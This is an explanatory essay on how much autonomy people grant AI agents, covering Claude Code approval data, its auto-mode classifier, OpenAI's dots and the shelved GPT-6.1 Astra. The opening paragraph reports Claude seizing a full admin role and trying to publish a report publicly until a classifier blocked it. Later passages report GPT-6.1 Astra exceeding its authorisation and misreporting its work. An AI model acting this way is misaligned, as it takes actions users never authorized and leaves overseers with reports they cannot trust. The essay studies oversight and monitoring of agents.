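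In two cases at Anthropic, Claude attempted a step the user had not requested. In one, the user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked both steps. Each could have completed the job the user requested, but nobody would have agreed to it.

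The ladder has no level for a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools so they can't do anything dangerous. A sandboxed agent may need no approvals and still be safer than one at level 5, because it can't reach anything important. Anthropic says the drawback is upkeep, since every new capability needs configuring.

### How much freedom do people give Claude Code?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed account of how people use these settings. It was published in February, before auto mode became the default, and analyzes millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' software that runs on Claude.

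People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic describes the increase as trust building steadily, and partly as people changing a cautious default to suit themselves.

That is plausible, but the comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out, a user had to average about five a day. Users that enthusiastic may have been more willing to trust Claude from the start, so the typical user's trust may have grown less than these figures suggest.

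Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. But someone who approves every step can stop Claude by refusing, and has little need to interrupt it. The higher rate may therefore mean that experienced users object by interrupting instead of refusing, and it doesn't show whether they catch as many mistakes that way.

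Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Nobody can closely watch a 45-minute turn while doing something else, so interruption probably works best on short turns, even though it matters more on long ones.

Claude also stopped to ask. It did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These were the most common reasons on each side:

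| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | The work was too slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
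| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asks more questions when the work is harder, as it should. However, the most common reason users interrupted Claude was to supply something it lacked or correct something it had gotten wrong. Claude probably should have asked first in some of these cases, which fits the tests in which models overlooked missing information. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

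In the other companies' software, the researchers examined 998,481 actions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. People were involved less often in complicated work (67 percent of actions) than in the simplest tasks (87 percent). Claude itself classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions involving a person are probably lower.

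### Why do people approve without reading?

By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its approval prompts weren't working well. Users approved 97 percent of them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt turned off, and 49.5 percent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule, often a very broad one, that let some commands run without approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 percent of the commands are harmless, someone who judged every command correctly would approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them, so they do object when they pay attention. But a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a routine command, and rejecting it may only mean they want a change.

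Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

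Asking is less useful when the user misses dangerous commands. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, running it would lose 100 points, and each prompt loses 0.1 points by interrupting the user. If she catches every dangerous command, a prompt saves 1 point on average, for a net gain of 0.9. If she catches 17 percent, the net gain falls to 0.07. If she catches 5 percent, there is a net loss of 0.05, and the assistant would do better not to ask.

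Horvitz's rule would understate the harm of asking if it were applied to one question at a time. Each prompt also makes the user a little less likely to read the next one, and so more likely to approve a dangerous command later. An assistant that ignores this effect will ask too often, even if every question looks worthwhile by itself.

Fatigue is only part of the explanation, though. About 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have recognized the danger, and others may not have cared because the code wasn't theirs. People working on their own projects might well do better than 13.6 percent, but the fall from 17 to 5 percent is harder to explain in these ways.

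The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. This is a good argument for the classifier, but a weaker one for removing people from the more serious decisions, because someone who sees only a few prompts a day may read them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

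Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and those who keep manual approval may do so because they work on systems where more can go wrong, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

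Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all of these tests. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October the company said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. For an ordinary step, the default has moved from level 5 to level 7 or 8.

### Where do OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line?

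OpenAI and Anthropic both require approval for the more serious types of action. OpenAI says the user must approve every purchase a dot makes. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026), users can set their own limits and confirmation rules, but they must always take part in changing an account password. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic says it built Duet to check with the user before sending messages, making payments, signing documents or deleting things.

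Anthropic also bars its agents from some actions. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Duet is not allowed to trade stocks or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier should never allow the agent to send private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

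These are fixed prohibitions, and user fatigue strengthens the case for them. If people approve almost everything, their approval of a large transfer is poor evidence that they want it. A ban will occasionally block a transfer the user wanted, but she can still make it by hand.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. OpenAI puts more emphasis on avoiding unnecessary questions. It says its dots have become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" while still checking before important actions. Its announcement gives no figures for either claim.

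Asking twice for the same permission is a waste, but it isn't always clear what the user has already permitted. Someone who tells her assistant to remind one client about a late payment may or may not want it to remind the next one. If the assistant interprets her permission broadly, it will ask fewer needless questions but more often do things she didn't authorize. A narrow interpretation will give her more prompts, and she will probably read fewer of them.

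### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also said it fell short in how it reported its work to users.

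According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could carry on with a task without asking permission and use outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe. It was also less likely to stop before a task was complete, which was an improvement. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

The two results may be connected. A model that keeps trying when it is blocked, for example by a broken link, will finish more work, but it will also exceed its authority when the obstacle is a limit the user set. But OpenAI hadn't identified the cause and said it would investigate. Neither report gives a rate, so it isn't clear how much worse the model was than its predecessor.

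The reporting problem may be more serious. At levels 7 and 8, the user relies on the assistant's account of what it did. If that account is inaccurate, she is in effect at level 9, where the computer determines what she finds out, even though she never chose that level.

The day after confirming the decision, OpenAI launched dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It also released two other models in the 6.1 series, Sol the same day and Terra on October 26. Its release notes up to October 30 do not list GPT-6.1 Astra, and Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that the company gave no new date.

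### Which ideas from the 1990s do these products follow?

Of Horvitz's twelve principles, the products most closely follow those about control and correction. Users can interrupt Claude Code at any time, and they can delete a task they no longer want a dot to handle. Duet's drafts and Pulse's cards, like LookOut's appointments, give people something to edit or ignore. The assistants also remember earlier conversations and adapt to feedback, as Maes wanted.

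Some of the displays provide the kind of visibility Shneiderman argued for. A dot's profile shows what it is working on and what it is monitoring, and InfoCity reports that users can open the screen of the dot's cloud computer to see what it is doing. However, users have to check these displays to see the work. The work is also less predictable than direct manipulation, because a user of auto mode can't easily tell beforehand which commands the classifier will block.

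These assistants neglect the principle about attention most. Users can tell Duet how often to write and about what. Diario TI's *Los dots de ChatGPT ya pueden escribir por iMessage y RCS* reports that users can have a dot text them only when something needs attention and leave routine news in the app. These rules concern how important a message is and don't take into account what the user is doing, so a text can arrive in the middle of a sentence as easily as after a finished task. That difference in timing had a large effect on annoyance in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment.

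The products also give users little control over the trade-offs. LookOut's users could set utilities or thresholds. Today's users can write rules about kinds of action, which are easier to understand than utilities, but in auto mode Anthropic mostly decides what the classifier treats as risky. Auto mode even sets aside a user's allow-rules if they are broad enough to let through almost any command. That is probably wise, given how many people had written such rules.

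Making auto mode the default also skips the gradual handover that Maes and Kozierok recommended. Claude Code's early users went through something like it over hundreds of sessions, although some may have delegated more only because they were tired of clicking to approve actions. A new user now starts with most decisions already delegated, before she has seen the assistant make a mistake.
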